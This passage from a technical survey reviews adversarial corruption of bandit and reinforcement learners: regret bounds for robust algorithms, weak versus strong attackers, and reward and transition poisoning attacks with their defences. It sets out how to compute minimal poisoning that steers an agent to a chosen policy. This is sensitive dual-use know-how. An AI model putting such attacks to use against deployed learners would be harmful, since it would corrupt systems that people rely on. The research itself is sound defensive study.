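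KC + Σ (log T/Δᵢ) · log((K/δ) log T).

In BARBAR's regret bound, C is added to the usual regret instead of multiplying it. Suppose the attacker uses all of C in one epoch of N rounds. Because BARBAR draws arms at random, an arm that gets 5% of the pulls also receives about 5% of the corruption, so its average moves by about C/N. To hide a gap of Δ, the attacker therefore needs C to be about ΔN. In the next epoch, BARBAR may then pull the wrong arm up to about 4N times and lose Δ each time. That is a loss of about 4ΔN, or 4C, for each wrong arm, and on the order of KC for all of them. Under arm elimination, the learner would lose Δ in every remaining round after the same mistake.

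Corruption in one epoch still affects later ones, because it changes how often BARBAR samples each arm and therefore how accurate the next estimates are. In the proof, this influence shrinks eightfold per epoch while the epochs grow fourfold, so the regret it adds halves each epoch and the total stays of order KC.

In the running example, KC is 200 and log T/Δ is 28, so the additive bound is a few hundred, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants, compared with almost 500,000 for hijacked UCB. But the constants are large. With the published settings and δ = 0.05, BARBAR pulls each arm about 9,000 times in its first epoch. Following the algorithm through the later epochs gives an expected loss of roughly 60,000 over the million rounds even if nobody attacks, which is large, though only an eighth of what hijacked UCB loses.

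BARBAR's regret can actually grow in proportion to KC. Suppose the best arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, and the attacker sets the best arm's reward to 0 for one whole epoch. All arms then look equal, so in the next epoch BARBAR pulls each of them about C times, including the K − 1 arms that give no reward. For algorithms in general, Gupta and colleagues proved only that the regret must be at least of order C. In their example, one arm gives a reward of 0 and the other gives 1, and in each of the first 2C rounds the attacker flips a coin and swaps the two rewards if it lands heads. The learner can't tell the arms apart during those rounds, even if it knows C.

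### Which rewards count as real

Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, gives bounds that grow only with the square root of C, which seems to contradict these results. If the smallest gap is Δ, an algorithm by Zimmert and Seldin called Tsallis-INF has regret of order

K log T/Δ + √(C · K log T/Δ).

Ito proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. In the running example with C increased to 10,000, the expression is about 800, far below C.

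This is because Ito calculates regret from the corrupted rewards. If an attacker erases 100 genuine clicks on headline A, a learner that neglected A has lost those clicks, but the loss does not appear in the corrupted record. Regret on the corrupted rewards can differ from regret on the true ones by up to 2C, because corruption can change the best arm's total and the learner's total by at most C each. A square-root bound on the corrupted rewards therefore becomes a bound of order K log T/Δ + C on the true ones. This agrees with Gupta and colleagues' lower bound and, for weak attackers and average regret, removes the factor K from their upper bound.

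Lykouris and colleagues also calculate regret from the corrupted rewards, yet their lower bound is linear in C. They consider how large the regret can be with reasonable probability, while Ito considers average regret, in which runs with negative regret can offset runs with large regret. Regret can be negative because a learner that switches arms at the right moments can beat the best fixed arm.

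The right measure depends on what the attacker changes. Lykouris and colleagues mention a restaurant with construction work next door. Its diners have a worse time, so a recommender should be judged by the altered ratings. Fake reviews leave the true experience unchanged, so the owner cares about regret on the true rewards. Most poisoning is like fake reviews, so the linear bounds are the relevant ones.

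*Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda, 2022) notes that an algorithm of this family with regret R on honest data typically has regret of order R + √(CR) under corruption. The corruption level can also describe quantities other than rewards. In *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026), the learner must respect limits, and C measures how much those limits drift. If the learner sees the outcome of every arm after each round, both its regret and its violations of the limits are of order √T + C.

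### Attackers who see the arm

So far the attacker has had to choose its changes before the learner draws an arm. Researchers usually call this a weak attacker. A strong attacker, like Jun and colleagues', sees the arm first and changes only the reward the learner is about to receive, so C counts only changes to the rewards of pulled arms.

Weak and strong attackers are equally effective against UCB. It chooses arms deterministically from past rewards, so a weak attacker can predict the choice and change only that arm's reward. The difference is large against a randomised learner. If the learner pulls an arm at random in one round out of 100, a weak attacker has to falsify that arm's reward in about 100 rounds to corrupt one observation, while a strong attacker can wait for the pull and falsify it once. This is why Ma and Zhou could hijack Exp3 with total corruption of order √T. A weak attacker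 would have had to falsify the rewards of every arm except the target in every round, with total corruption proportional to T. The layered algorithm and BARBAR also rely on random sampling for protection, so their guarantees don't cover strong attackers.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) designed learners to withstand the strong attacker in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. If the learner knows C, or an upper limit on it, arm elimination with the wider intervals is enough. The learner eliminates an arm with gap Δ after about log T/Δ² + C/Δ pulls. Each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the arm contributes about log T/Δ + C, and the total regret is of order Σ log T/Δᵢ + KC. Lykouris and colleagues' analysis of the same algorithm had given a bound in which C was divided by the gap.

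No algorithm can avoid the factor K here. Suppose one arm gives a small reward ε, the others give nothing, and the attacker changes the good arm's reward to 0 whenever the learner pulls it. The attacker's budget C allows this C/ε times. The learner doesn't know which arm is good, so it has to pull many arms C/ε times each to find out. That takes on the order of KC/ε rounds, each adding about ε to the regret, for a total on the order of KC. A weak attacker would have to falsify the good arm's reward in every round, so its budget would run out after C/ε rounds and the regret would be only about C.

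A strong attacker whose budget is unknown is much harder to resist. If an algorithm has regret R on uncorrupted data, an attack with a budget on the order of R can force regret proportional to T. An algorithm with logarithmic regret is therefore always vulnerable to an attack with a logarithmic budget. For UCB, a successful attack also needs at least a logarithmic budget. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, proved that UCB pulls every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t, for large t, whatever the rewards, so an attacker with a budget much smaller than log T can't permanently suppress the best arm.

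A learner can tolerate more corruption only by incurring more regret on honest data. Wang and colleagues' algorithm for unknown budgets works in phases that double in length, and it assumes a smaller corruption budget in each successive phase. In early phases, the assumed budget exceeds the true one, so the algorithm keeps the best arm. Later, the assumed budget may be too small and the algorithm may drop the best arm, but it keeps some arm with nearly the same mean. With K arms, T rounds and a true budget of C, the regret is of order √(KT) + KC², up to logarithmic factors. They also proved that if an algorithm's regret bound has the form √T plus a power of C, the exponent of C must be at least 2.

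A second algorithm runs copies with assumed budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and learns which copy does best. Its bound is better only if C is larger than about T^(4/9), which is 464 for a million rounds.

The table compares the bounds on true regret in the running example (K = 2, Δ = 0.5, T = one million, C = 100). The example values leave out constants and extra logarithmic factors.

| Learner | Attacker | C known? | Order of regret | Example |
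|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | Weak or strong | No | T | 500,000 |
| Layers (Lykouris and colleagues) | Weak | No | KC · Σ 1/Δᵢ | 400 |
| BARBAR (Gupta and colleagues) | Weak | No | KC + Σ log T/Δᵢ | 230 |
| Elimination with wider intervals (Wang and colleagues) | Strong | Yes | KC + Σ log T/Δᵢ | 230 |
| Phased elimination (Wang and colleagues) | Strong | No | √(KT) + KC² | 21,000 |

Knowing the corruption budget helps by about a factor of 100 here, but in practice an owner can rarely put a reliable upper limit on the number of fake clicks.

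### Trusting surprising observations less

Arm elimination depends on pulling the same arms repeatedly. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) points out that it doesn't carry over to contextual learners, which may face a different, possibly infinite, set of choices with each visitor. Even with a fixed set of choices, the elimination algorithm for linear bandits in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) has a corruption term of order d^(3/2) · C for known C, where d is the number of features.

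Some observations affect a linear learner's estimated weights far more than others. If a site has seen thousands of city residents and one farmer, a fake click from the farmer largely determines the estimated weight for "farmer". Earlier analyses allowed for the worst case in every round, which gave a corruption term of order dC√T. With d = 10, T = one million and C = 100, that term is one million, equal to T, so the guarantee is uninformative.

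He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, solved this by giving uncertain observations less weight. Let u be the learner's uncertainty about the chosen action, which is large if the action's features differ from those in past data. LinUCB-type algorithms already calculate u for their exploration bonus. The new observation enters the regression with weight

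w = min(1, α/u).

A false reward that differs from the true one by c can move the estimate by at most about c · w · u, which is never more than αc. The total corruption can therefore move it by at most αC, however the attacker times the changes. These movements are measured relative to the uncertainty in each direction. Setting α to about √d/C, as He and colleagues do, limits the corruption's total effect to about √d, the same as that of ordinary noise.

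Giving honest observations less weight slows learning, which is how corruption adds to the regret. The uncertainties in the rounds with reduced weight add up to at most about d/α, or √d · C. The regret in each round is at most about √d times the uncertainty, so these rounds contribute about dC. The full bound holds against strong attackers and is of order d√T + dC, up to logarithmic factors, with matching lower bounds for both terms. In the example, it comes to 10,000 + 1,000.

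If C is unknown, the learner can use a guess in its place. The bound then holds with the guess substituted for C as long as the true corruption is below the guess. If the corruption is higher, regret can be proportional to T. A guess of √T does not change the order of the bound, because the dC term is then no larger than d√T. He and colleagues proved that no algorithm with regret of order d√T on honest data can tolerate substantially more than √T corruption from a strong attacker. This limit does not apply to weak attackers, for whom they show that an existing method for adapting to unknown corruption, combined with their weights, achieves regret of order d√T + dC without knowing C.

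### When the true rewards are hostile too

In all these linear results, the uncorrupted rewards follow one fixed rule. In an adversarial linear bandit, the feature weights can change every round, and an opponent may choose them. If a separate attacker also falsifies the rewards the learner observes, the learner can't simply treat the false rewards as part of the changing rule, because a strong attacker's changes depend on the action drawn and so needn't be linear in the features, and because regret is still measured on the rewards before falsification.

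*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) explains why strong attackers are so effective here. Algorithms for adversarial rewards usually divide each observed reward by the probability of the action that produced it, to make up for rounds in which they didn't try that action. If the probability is 1/100, a reward of 0.5 counts as 50. A weak attacker gains nothing from this on average, since the large multiplier applies in only one round out of 100. A strong attacker can wait for that round and shift the estimate by 100 for each unit of corruption.

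The best previous bound, from Liu and colleagues in 2024, was of order √(d³T) + dC. Its first term is √d times larger than the regret without corruption. Liu and colleagues left open whether this extra factor was necessary, and Di and Gu showed that it isn't. Their algorithm gives each action a radius, which replaces the inverse probability and limits how far one observation can move the reward estimates. The radii can grow during the run but never shrink. The rule that sets the sampling probabilities includes a bonus, based on these radii, that cancels the errors from corruption and noise.

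For K actions, the regret is of order √(dT log K) + dC, up to logarithmic factors. For a general set of actions, Di and Gu apply the algorithm to a fine grid of points and get d√T + dC, which matches the known lower bounds. With d = 10 and a million rounds, the first term falls from about 32,000 to 10,000. This settles the rate for strong attackers with a known budget, and it matches the rate He and colleagues obtained for fixed rewards. The algorithm's main weakness is that it needs too much computation, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with d. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm with this rate for general action sets.

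### Checking a few rewards

Every bound so far gets worse as C grows, and once C is comparable to T, no algorithm can give a useful guarantee from the corrupted rewards alone. Rangi and colleagues let the learner pay to see the true reward in any round, for example through a secure channel or an audit of the click.

A learner can defeat even a strong attacker with an unlimited budget by checking a modest number of rewards. Rangi and colleagues adapted a simple method that explores all the arms and then commits to the best one. Checking rewards during exploration keeps false ones from influencing the choice, and the learner no longer needs rewards after committing. This restores regret of order log T, and the expected number of checks is also of order log T. They proved that any algorithm with logarithmic regret on uncorrupted data needs at least this many checks to recover fully. Because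 the simple method may still be exploring when the run ends, they also built a version of UCB with the same guarantee.

These results put no upper limit on the number of checks. Arms with nearly equal means take longer to tell apart, so a learner can't know beforehand how many checks it will need. With a fixed limit B that is a vanishing share of T, full recovery from an unlimited attacker is impossible. If the attacker is weak and has a limited budget, a version of BARBAR with checks has regret of order min(C, T/√B), up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds and 10,000 checks, T/√B is 10,000, so checking 1% of the rewards starts to help once the corruption exceeds about 10,000, and further corruption does not raise the bound. Rangi and colleagues left open whether a fixed number of checks can give similar protection against a strong attacker with a limited budget.

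## Steering an agent to a policy of the attacker's choice (from 2019)

An attacker who poisons a bandit promotes one arm. In an MDP, the attacker has to influence the agent's choice in every state, and each choice depends on later rewards as well as the immediate one. Much of the method for this comes from research on incentives.

### Payments and shaping rewards

In *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) used the term "policy teaching" for the problem of influencing an agent whose actions can't be dictated, as when a teacher offers gold stars for correct answers or a firm offers discounts. Their "interested party" has a limited budget and can pay the agent for being in certain states, but may not punish it. If the interested party knows the agent's own rewards, it can find the cheapest payments that make the agent strictly prefer a chosen policy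 by solving a linear program, which standard software does quickly. Some policies can't be induced this way, because payments that depend only on the state can't make an agent strictly prefer staying put in each of two states.

*Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (2008), by the same two researchers, proves that the problem becomes NP-hard if the interested party must also find the affordable policy that benefits it most. If the agent's rewards are unknown, the interested party can guess them, offer payments that would work if the guess were right, and use the agent's response to rule out wrong guesses. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) gives a fast version of this procedure and tests it on a simulated advertising network.

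A small example shows how payments differ from an attack. An agent lives in a world with two states, A and B. In each state it can stay or move to the other one, and the discount factor is 0.9. The only reward is 1 for each step the agent stays in B, so it moves to B and stays there. Staying in B is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Suppose someone wants the agent to stay in A instead, and to return to A whenever it is in B. If they can only pay the agent, and want each target action's Q-value to exceed the alternative's by 0.1, they have to add about 1.22 to the reward for every step in A, indefinitely.

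Reward shaping adds rewards to speed up learning, but it can go wrong. In a well-known case, an agent was learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal, and a shaping reward that had seemed sensible led it to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that do not come from a "potential", a number φ(s) attached to each state. Potential-based shaping adds

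γ · φ(s′) − φ(s)

to the reward for a step from s to s′. Along any route these additions cancel out, except for the potential of the starting state, so every policy's total from that state shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from simple rescaling, any other change to the rewards can alter the best policy in some environment. Wiewiora (2003) proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the agent's Q-values at the potentials.

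Unlike shaping, poisoning is meant to change which policy is best. In the two-state world, the attacker lowers the reward for moving from A to B by 0.1 and the reward for staying in B by 1.1. An agent that follows the target policy then earns 0 from either state. Moving from A to B and staying in B each have a Q-value of −0.1, so the target action is better by 0.1 in each state.

| Action | True reward | With payments | With shaping (φ = 9 for A, 10 for B) | Under attack |
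|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 1.22 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 1.22 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | 0 | −1.9 | 0 |
| Where the agent settles | B | A | B | A |

The size of a reward change is a poor guide to whether it is harmful. The shaping in the table changes the four rewards by a total of 3.8 without altering the agent's behaviour, whereas the attack reverses that behaviour with a total change of 1.2.

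### Editing a stored batch

In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) attacked learners that train on a stored batch of records, each holding a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The simpler victim has a finite number of states and actions. It estimates transition probabilities by counting and rewards by averaging, then computes the best policy for the resulting model. The attacker can read the whole batch, knows how the victim builds its model, and changes only the rewards.

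The attacker looks for new rewards r that differ as little as possible from the original rewards r⁰:

minimise ‖r − r⁰‖, subject to

- R̂(s, a) = the average of the new rewards recorded for action a in state s
- Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ · Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · Q(s′, π†(s′))
- Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every action a other than π†(s)

Here π† is the target policy, P̂ is the victim's estimate of the transitions, and ε is the margin by which the target action's Q-value must exceed that of any other action. Q-values normally involve a maximum over the next actions, which would complicate the problem. The attacker can replace this maximum with the Q-value of the target action, because the last condition guarantees that the target action is best. All the conditions are then linear, and standard software finds the smallest attack for the chosen margin.

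An attacker who can set rewards to any value can induce any target policy, by choosing the Q-values first and then computing the rewards that produce them. To give each target action a Q-value of ε and every other action a Q-value of 0, the attacker sets their rewards to (1 − γ)ε and −γε respectively. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, these are 0.01 and −0.09.

The size of the attack depends on how bad the target policy looks in the clean data. Ma and colleagues define the target's shortfall as the largest amount by which any target action trails the best alternative in Q-value, plus ε. If the attacker measures the attack by its largest single change, the smallest attack lies between (1 − γ)/2 and (1 + γ)/2 times the shortfall. In the two-state world, staying in B has a Q-value of 10 and moving to A has 8.1, so with ε = 0.1 the shortfall is 2 and the bounds are 0.1 and 1.9. The attacker achieves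 the true minimum, 0.55, by raising the rewards for both target actions by 0.55 and lowering the reward for staying in B by 0.55. If the attacker instead minimises the sum of the changes, the attack tends to alter only a few records, which may be easier to do and harder to detect.

In two simulated mazes, Ma and colleagues made the learner take a path of their choice. One maze had two exits. The farther exit gave a larger reward, but each step reduced the agent's total reward by 1, so its best plan was to take the nearer one. The attack made it go to the farther exit instead. The Euclidean norm of the changes to the rewards was about 3% of the norm of the original rewards in this maze and 12% in the other. The training data for both mazes had one record for each action in each state, so these experiments don't show how well the attack works on uneven data.

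The second victim was a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller for systems such as vehicles. The system's next state is a linear function of the current state and the control force, plus noise, and the loss is quadratic in the state and the force. The best controller is linear in the state. The attacker can therefore only choose a target that is the best controller for some quadratic loss. To meet this condition, Ma and colleagues write down a loss for the attacker's destination and solve for the controller that minimises it. The smallest poisoning is hard to find because the victim's fitting procedure is an optimisation problem inside the attacker's. Ma and colleagues solve a stricter but easier version, so the attack may change the rewards more than necessary.

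In their test, a simulated vehicle started at position (1, 1). A controller trained on 400 clean records drove it to (0, 0), while one trained on poisoned records drove it close to (0, 1). The changes to the rewards had a norm of 0.73, about 0.6% of the original rewards' norm of 112.94. The target was mild, though, since it kept the vehicle's steering response almost unchanged and only moved the destination.

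### Rewards, transitions or both

The attacks on stored batches change only rewards. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can change either the rewards or the transitions of an MDP. The attacker is assumed to know the whole MDP, an assumption that later work drops. Later in 2020, Rakhsha and colleagues extended the analysis to changes in both at once and to discounted rewards.

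They rate each policy by its score ρ, which in the original version is the average reward per step over the long run. The attacker looks for the smallest change to the environment such that

ρ(target) ≥ ρ(π) + ε for every other policy π.

Even a problem with 100 states and two actions has about 10³⁰ policies besides the target. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker needs to check only the target's "neighbours", which differ from it in a single state, and in this example there are 100 of them.

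A target policy that beats every neighbour by at least ε also beats every other policy by at least ε, because a policy in an MDP is optimal if no one-state change improves it. Suppose another policy differs from the target in five states, and the agent can choose only between the two policies' actions in each state. The target beats its neighbours, so it is the best policy available. The other policy is not optimal, so some one-state change must improve it, and the only possible change is a switch to the target's action. Repeating this step removes the differences one at a time, without lowering the score, until only one is left. The original policy therefore scores no higher than some neighbour of the target, which scores at least ε below the target.

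A margin in score is harder to achieve than the same margin in Q-value. The target's lead in score over a neighbour equals its lead in Q-value at the state where they differ, multiplied by the share of time the neighbour spends in that state. If this share is 10%, a score margin of 0.1 requires a lead of 1 in Q-value. If the neighbour never visits that state, no lead in Q-value is large enough. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore assume that every policy keeps visiting every state. The two-state world violates this assumption because an agent that stays in A never visits B again, so the margin in that example is in Q-values.

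For attacks on rewards, the important quantity is how far the attacker must lower a competing action a in state s if it leaves the target's own rewards alone:

χ(s, a) = [ρ(neighbour) − ρ(target) + ε] / μ(s),

or zero if this is negative. Here μ(s) is the share of time the neighbour spends in s. If the neighbour earns 0.3 per step, the target earns 0.1, the margin is 0.1 and the neighbour spends a quarter of its time in s, the reward has to fall by 0.3/0.25 = 1.2. Measured by the largest single change, the smallest attack lies between α/2 and 1 times the largest χ. The coefficient α is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two state-action pairs. In the four-state chain that Rakhsha and colleagues used for their simulations, each action fails 10% of the time and sends the agent to a random state, so α is 0.1 and the lower bound is only 5% of the upper one.

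An attacker who can change only the transitions may fail. In the two-state world, both target actions give a reward of 0, so the target policy earns nothing wherever they lead. Choosing to stay in B gives an immediate reward of 1, even if the attacker then sends the agent to A, so no change to the transitions can make the target policy better. The attack is also impossible if all rewards are equal, because the agent then has no reason to prefer one state to another.

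Rakhsha and colleagues give a sufficient condition for attacks on transitions to succeed. The attacker redirects each competing action towards the state with the lowest value under the target policy. This works if the target action's immediate reward and future prospects together exceed those of the redirected action by enough. The required gap grows with ε and with the time the agent takes to travel between states under the target policy. In the chain, these attacks became impossible once the margin exceeded 0.85 with average rewards, or 0.75 with discounted rewards.

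Combining the two kinds of change reduces the size of the attack, because the attacker can use the more efficient kind for each action. Suppose a competing action leads half the time to a state worth 2 more than the worst state. With a discount factor of 0.99, redirecting that half to the worst state lowers the action's Q-value by 0.99 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.99. In their simulations, Rakhsha and colleagues measure an attack's size by weighting each unit of reward change by 3 and each unit of probability change, summed over all next states, by 1. By this measure, the redirection has size 1, while the same drop through the reward would have size 2.97. Redirecting is the better option whenever the original next state is worth at least about 0.67 more than the worst state. If redirecting as much as possible isn't enough, the attacker also lowers the reward.

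The relative difficulty of changing rewards and transitions is an assumption, and it determines how much effort the attacker saves by changing both. If transitions are hard to change, as they might be for someone who has to manipulate a whole market, the joint attack reduces to an attack on rewards.

### A planner and an online learner

The best attack also depends on whether the victim plans or learns online. A planner receives the poisoned environment once, so the attacker can change any reward in it without further penalty, but an online learner collects rewards at every step, and the attacker is penalized each time it alters one.

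In the two-state world, the attack with the smallest single change raises the reward for staying in A by 0.55. An online learner under this attack would soon stay in A, and the attacker would then have to add 0.55 at every step, or about 550,000 over a million steps. The attack in the table changes a reward only when the learner departs from the target policy, by 0.1 or 1.1 each time, so 1,000 departures would need a total change of at most 1,100. Jun and colleagues gained the same advantage in bandits by lowering the rewards of the other arms.

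Rakhsha and colleagues therefore leave the rewards and transitions of the target's own actions unchanged when they attack an online learner. The learner then experiences an environment in which the target is the best policy by ε, and its own regret guarantee limits how often it departs. The expected number of departures is at most

(μ_max/ε) · (expected regret + 2 · max|V|),

where μ_max, which is at most 1, is the largest share of time any neighbour spends in the state where it differs from the target, and V is the target's value relative to its average reward. If the regret over a million steps is 1,000, max|V| is 5 and ε is 0.1, the learner departs at most 10,100 times, or in about 1% of steps. A larger margin reduces the number of departures but requires a larger change at each one.

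The joint attack is normally hard to compute, because changing the transitions also changes how often each policy visits each state. Keeping the target's own transitions fixed also makes the computation easier, because the problem splits into a small, easy one for each competing action. The times below are for a chain of 100 states.

| Attack | Always possible? | Time to compute | Total change against a no-regret online learner |
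|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | Yes | 0.6 s | Grows in proportion to the number of steps |
| Transitions only | No | 127 s | Grows in proportion to the number of steps |
| Both | Yes | 273 s | Grows in proportion to the number of steps |
| Both, target's actions untouched | Yes | 1.3 s | Grows more slowly than the number of steps |

The simulations used the four-state chain and a navigation task with nine states. The unrestricted joint attack needed much smaller changes than the restricted one against a planner. Against online learners, the restricted attack made the agent follow the target with little effort, while the unrestricted one required the attacker to keep making changes at every step. The type of learner also mattered. The average change per step kept falling against UCRL, a no-regret algorithm that applies UCB's approach to MDPs, but levelled off against Q-learning with a fixed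 exploration rate, because that agent never stops trying other actions. Rakhsha and colleagues caution that two learning algorithms are too few to show which kinds are most vulnerable.

### A planner that suspects tampering

An attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible stops once the target policy is better by a margin of ε, so every action it had to make less attractive ends up exactly ε behind the target. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) uses this pattern to protect a planner that sees only the poisoned rewards. Unlike the bandit defences, it assumes no limit on the total corruption.

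Suppose there is one state with two actions, and the agent sees rewards of 0.5 and 0.4. If an attacker with ε = 0.1 changed the rewards, the first action is the target. Because the attacker minimises the Euclidean norm of its changes, it raised the first reward and lowered the second by the same amount x. The true rewards are then 0.5 − x and 0.4 + x, where x could be any non-negative number. An agent that maximises the observed rewards takes the first action and could earn arbitrarily little. An agent that picks each action half the time earns 0.45 on average, whatever x is. If the true rewards are 0.2 and 0.7, for example, the first agent earns 0.5 less than the best action would, and the second earns 0.25 less on average.

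In a full MDP, the planner works out every original reward function that would have led the attacker to the rewards it now sees, and chooses the policy with the best worst case. Banihashem and colleagues reduce this to a linear program. The resulting policy earns at least as much on the true rewards as on the poisoned ones, so the planner can calculate a guaranteed minimum. On a version of the four-state chain, the attacker's target policy scored −0.42 on the true rewards, the defence policy scored 0.03 and the best policy scored 0.34. (The published caption appears to swap the target policy's scores on the true and poisoned rewards.)

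Even with this guarantee, the defence policy can do worse than the attacker's target policy. If actions don't affect which states come next, and the defence policy scores nearly as well as the target on the poisoned rewards, the defence removes at least about half of the loss. In the one-state example it removes exactly half. The guaranteed share shrinks as actions affect the next state more. For other environments, Banihashem and colleagues give a condition that the defence policy must meet. If it doesn't, there are original reward functions, consistent with the evidence, under which it does worse than the target by an arbitrarily large margin.

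The planner also has to guess an upper limit on ε. If there has been an attack, setting the limit too high does no harm, because the planner can still read the true ε from the smallest gap in the poisoned rewards. If there has been no attack, a high limit makes the planner mistake a natural gap for tampering. In the one-state example, it would needlessly give up 0.05 per step. If the limit is too low, the planner adopts the target policy and has no protection.

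An attacker who knows the limit can exploit this. If the true rewards are 0.2 and 0.7 and the limit is 0.1, the attacker can create a gap of 0.2 by changing each reward by 0.35 instead of 0.3, and the planner then treats the rewards as genuine. Banihashem and colleagues acknowledge that a strategic attacker could choose a larger margin, but they do not solve the resulting game between attacker and planner.

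The guaranteed minimum also depends on the attacker making the smallest change in the Euclidean norm. If the attacker instead raises only the first action's reward, from 0.2 to 0.8, the poisoned rewards are 0.8 and 0.7. The planner then calculates a minimum of 0.75 for an even mix, but the mix earns 0.45. Random noise added after the attack also weakens the defence, because it blurs the exact gaps the defence relies on, though in Banihashem and colleagues' simulations the defence still did better than no defence. Accepting gaps within 0.1 of ε, instead of within 0.0001, made it more robust to noise but could lower its score when there was none.

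## Reinforcement learners that tolerate corruption (from 2019)

Banihashem and colleagues' defence protects a planner against one kind of attack. An agent that learns online needs a regret bound that holds against any attack and grows with the total corruption C, as bandit learners have. Researchers usually study this problem in an episodic setting, where the agent plays T episodes of H steps each, returns to the start after every episode, and can change its policy between episodes. The attacker can falsify rewards, transitions or both.

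### Why states make the defence harder

A false transition can do more damage than a false reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent has gone through a door in a maze ten times. A false reward on one visit changes the door's average reward by at most 0.1. If the attacker instead makes the door lead once to a room where the agent could collect 10 more reward than usual, the door's estimated value rises by 1, and the estimates for the squares leading to the door rise too.

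Optimistic exploration makes this worse. UCBVI, a standard algorithm for episodic problems, adds a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions, as UCB does, and assigns the maximum value to any state it has never visited. Suppose that maximum is 10, and in a single false transition, the door leads to an unexplored room that the agent can't reach. After trying the door n times, the agent estimates a 1/n chance of getting there, which adds 10/n to the door's estimated value. If the door is really 0.1 worse than the best action, the agent keeps trying it until n is about 100.

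Arm elimination, the basis of several bandit defences, doesn't rely on optimism, but it explores too slowly. If reaching a reward takes 20 correct choices, each between two actions, an agent that chooses at random among the remaining actions reaches it in about one episode in a million. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019) proved in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* that the regret of plain elimination can grow exponentially with episode length.

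### Layers that can take over mid-episode

Their own algorithm combines optimism with the layered bandit learner of 2018, but runs a copy of UCBVI in each layer instead of arm elimination. As in the bandit learner, slower layers are exposed to less of the corruption and override faster ones, but they now rule out actions separately in each state.

In a bandit, a slow layer can check any arm that a faster layer selects. In an MDP, the two layers may visit different parts of the environment, in which case the slow one learns nothing about the states where the fast one goes wrong. Lykouris and colleagues therefore let a slower layer take over at any step of an episode, from whatever state the agent has reached under the faster layer. The episode's data goes to the last layer in charge.

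A second change deals with bad actions. UCBVI stops choosing an action once its upper estimate is low enough, but other layers can't use this as proof that the action is bad. Each layer therefore calculates two upper estimates and uses the lower one. The first comes from the layer's own small, mostly clean sample. The second comes from all the data, with a bonus wide enough for layer ℓ to tolerate 2^ℓ corrupted episodes.

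The attacker in this model can replace the whole MDP for an episode. It sees the probabilities with which the learner will pick a policy but not the policy drawn, so it is a weak attacker. C is the number of corrupted episodes, and the learner doesn't need to know it. Leaving out factors for the number of states, actions and steps, the regret is of order

C√T + C².

If good and bad actions are clearly separated, a quantity that depends on the gap between them and grows only logarithmically with T can replace √T. With √T, the expression is 110,000 for T = 1,000,000 episodes and C = 100 corrupted ones. Once C reaches √T, or 1,000, the expression exceeds T and guarantees nothing. In a linear MDP, where rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, the bound is of order C²√T and stops guaranteeing anything at about 32 corrupted episodes.

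### Adding C instead of multiplying

*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) removed the product of C and √T from the regret bound. It also measured corruption by its size. Reward corruption, Cʳ, is the sum over all steps of the largest change to any reward, and transition corruption, Cᵖ, is the same sum for next-state probabilities. This measure differs from Lykouris and colleagues' count of corrupted episodes when changes are small and widespread. If an attacker shifts every reward by 0.0001 in a million ten-step episodes, their count is one million, but Cʳ is only 1,000.

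Chen and colleagues treat every policy as an arm of BARBAR, the bandit algorithm that never eliminates an arm. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ policies, too many to try individually, but episodes played under one policy contain transitions that help evaluate others. The number of episodes needed to estimate every policy's value to within ε grows as log N/ε², where N is the number of policies and log N is about 69 in this example. If the transitions are too corrupted for this to work, the procedure doesn't finish on time, and the learner can infer that Cᵖ is large.

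Against a weak attacker, with neither kind of corruption known, the regret is of order

√T + (1 + Cᵖ)(Cᵖ + Cʳ).

If the attacker changes only rewards, Cᵖ is zero and the bound is √T + Cʳ, or about 1,100 for a million episodes and Cʳ = 100. If the attacker changes only transitions by the same amount, the bound is about 11,000, because Cᵖ is squared.

A second algorithm handles a strong attacker, who sees each action before deciding what to change, with regret of order √T + (Cᵖ + Cʳ)². A bandit is an MDP with a single state, so the bandit lower bound for strong attackers applies here too, and no algorithm that doesn't know the amount of corruption can improve on the squared term. The main drawback of both algorithms is computing time, because evaluating 2¹⁰⁰ policies is infeasible even though it takes few episodes.

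### Choosing among guesses of C

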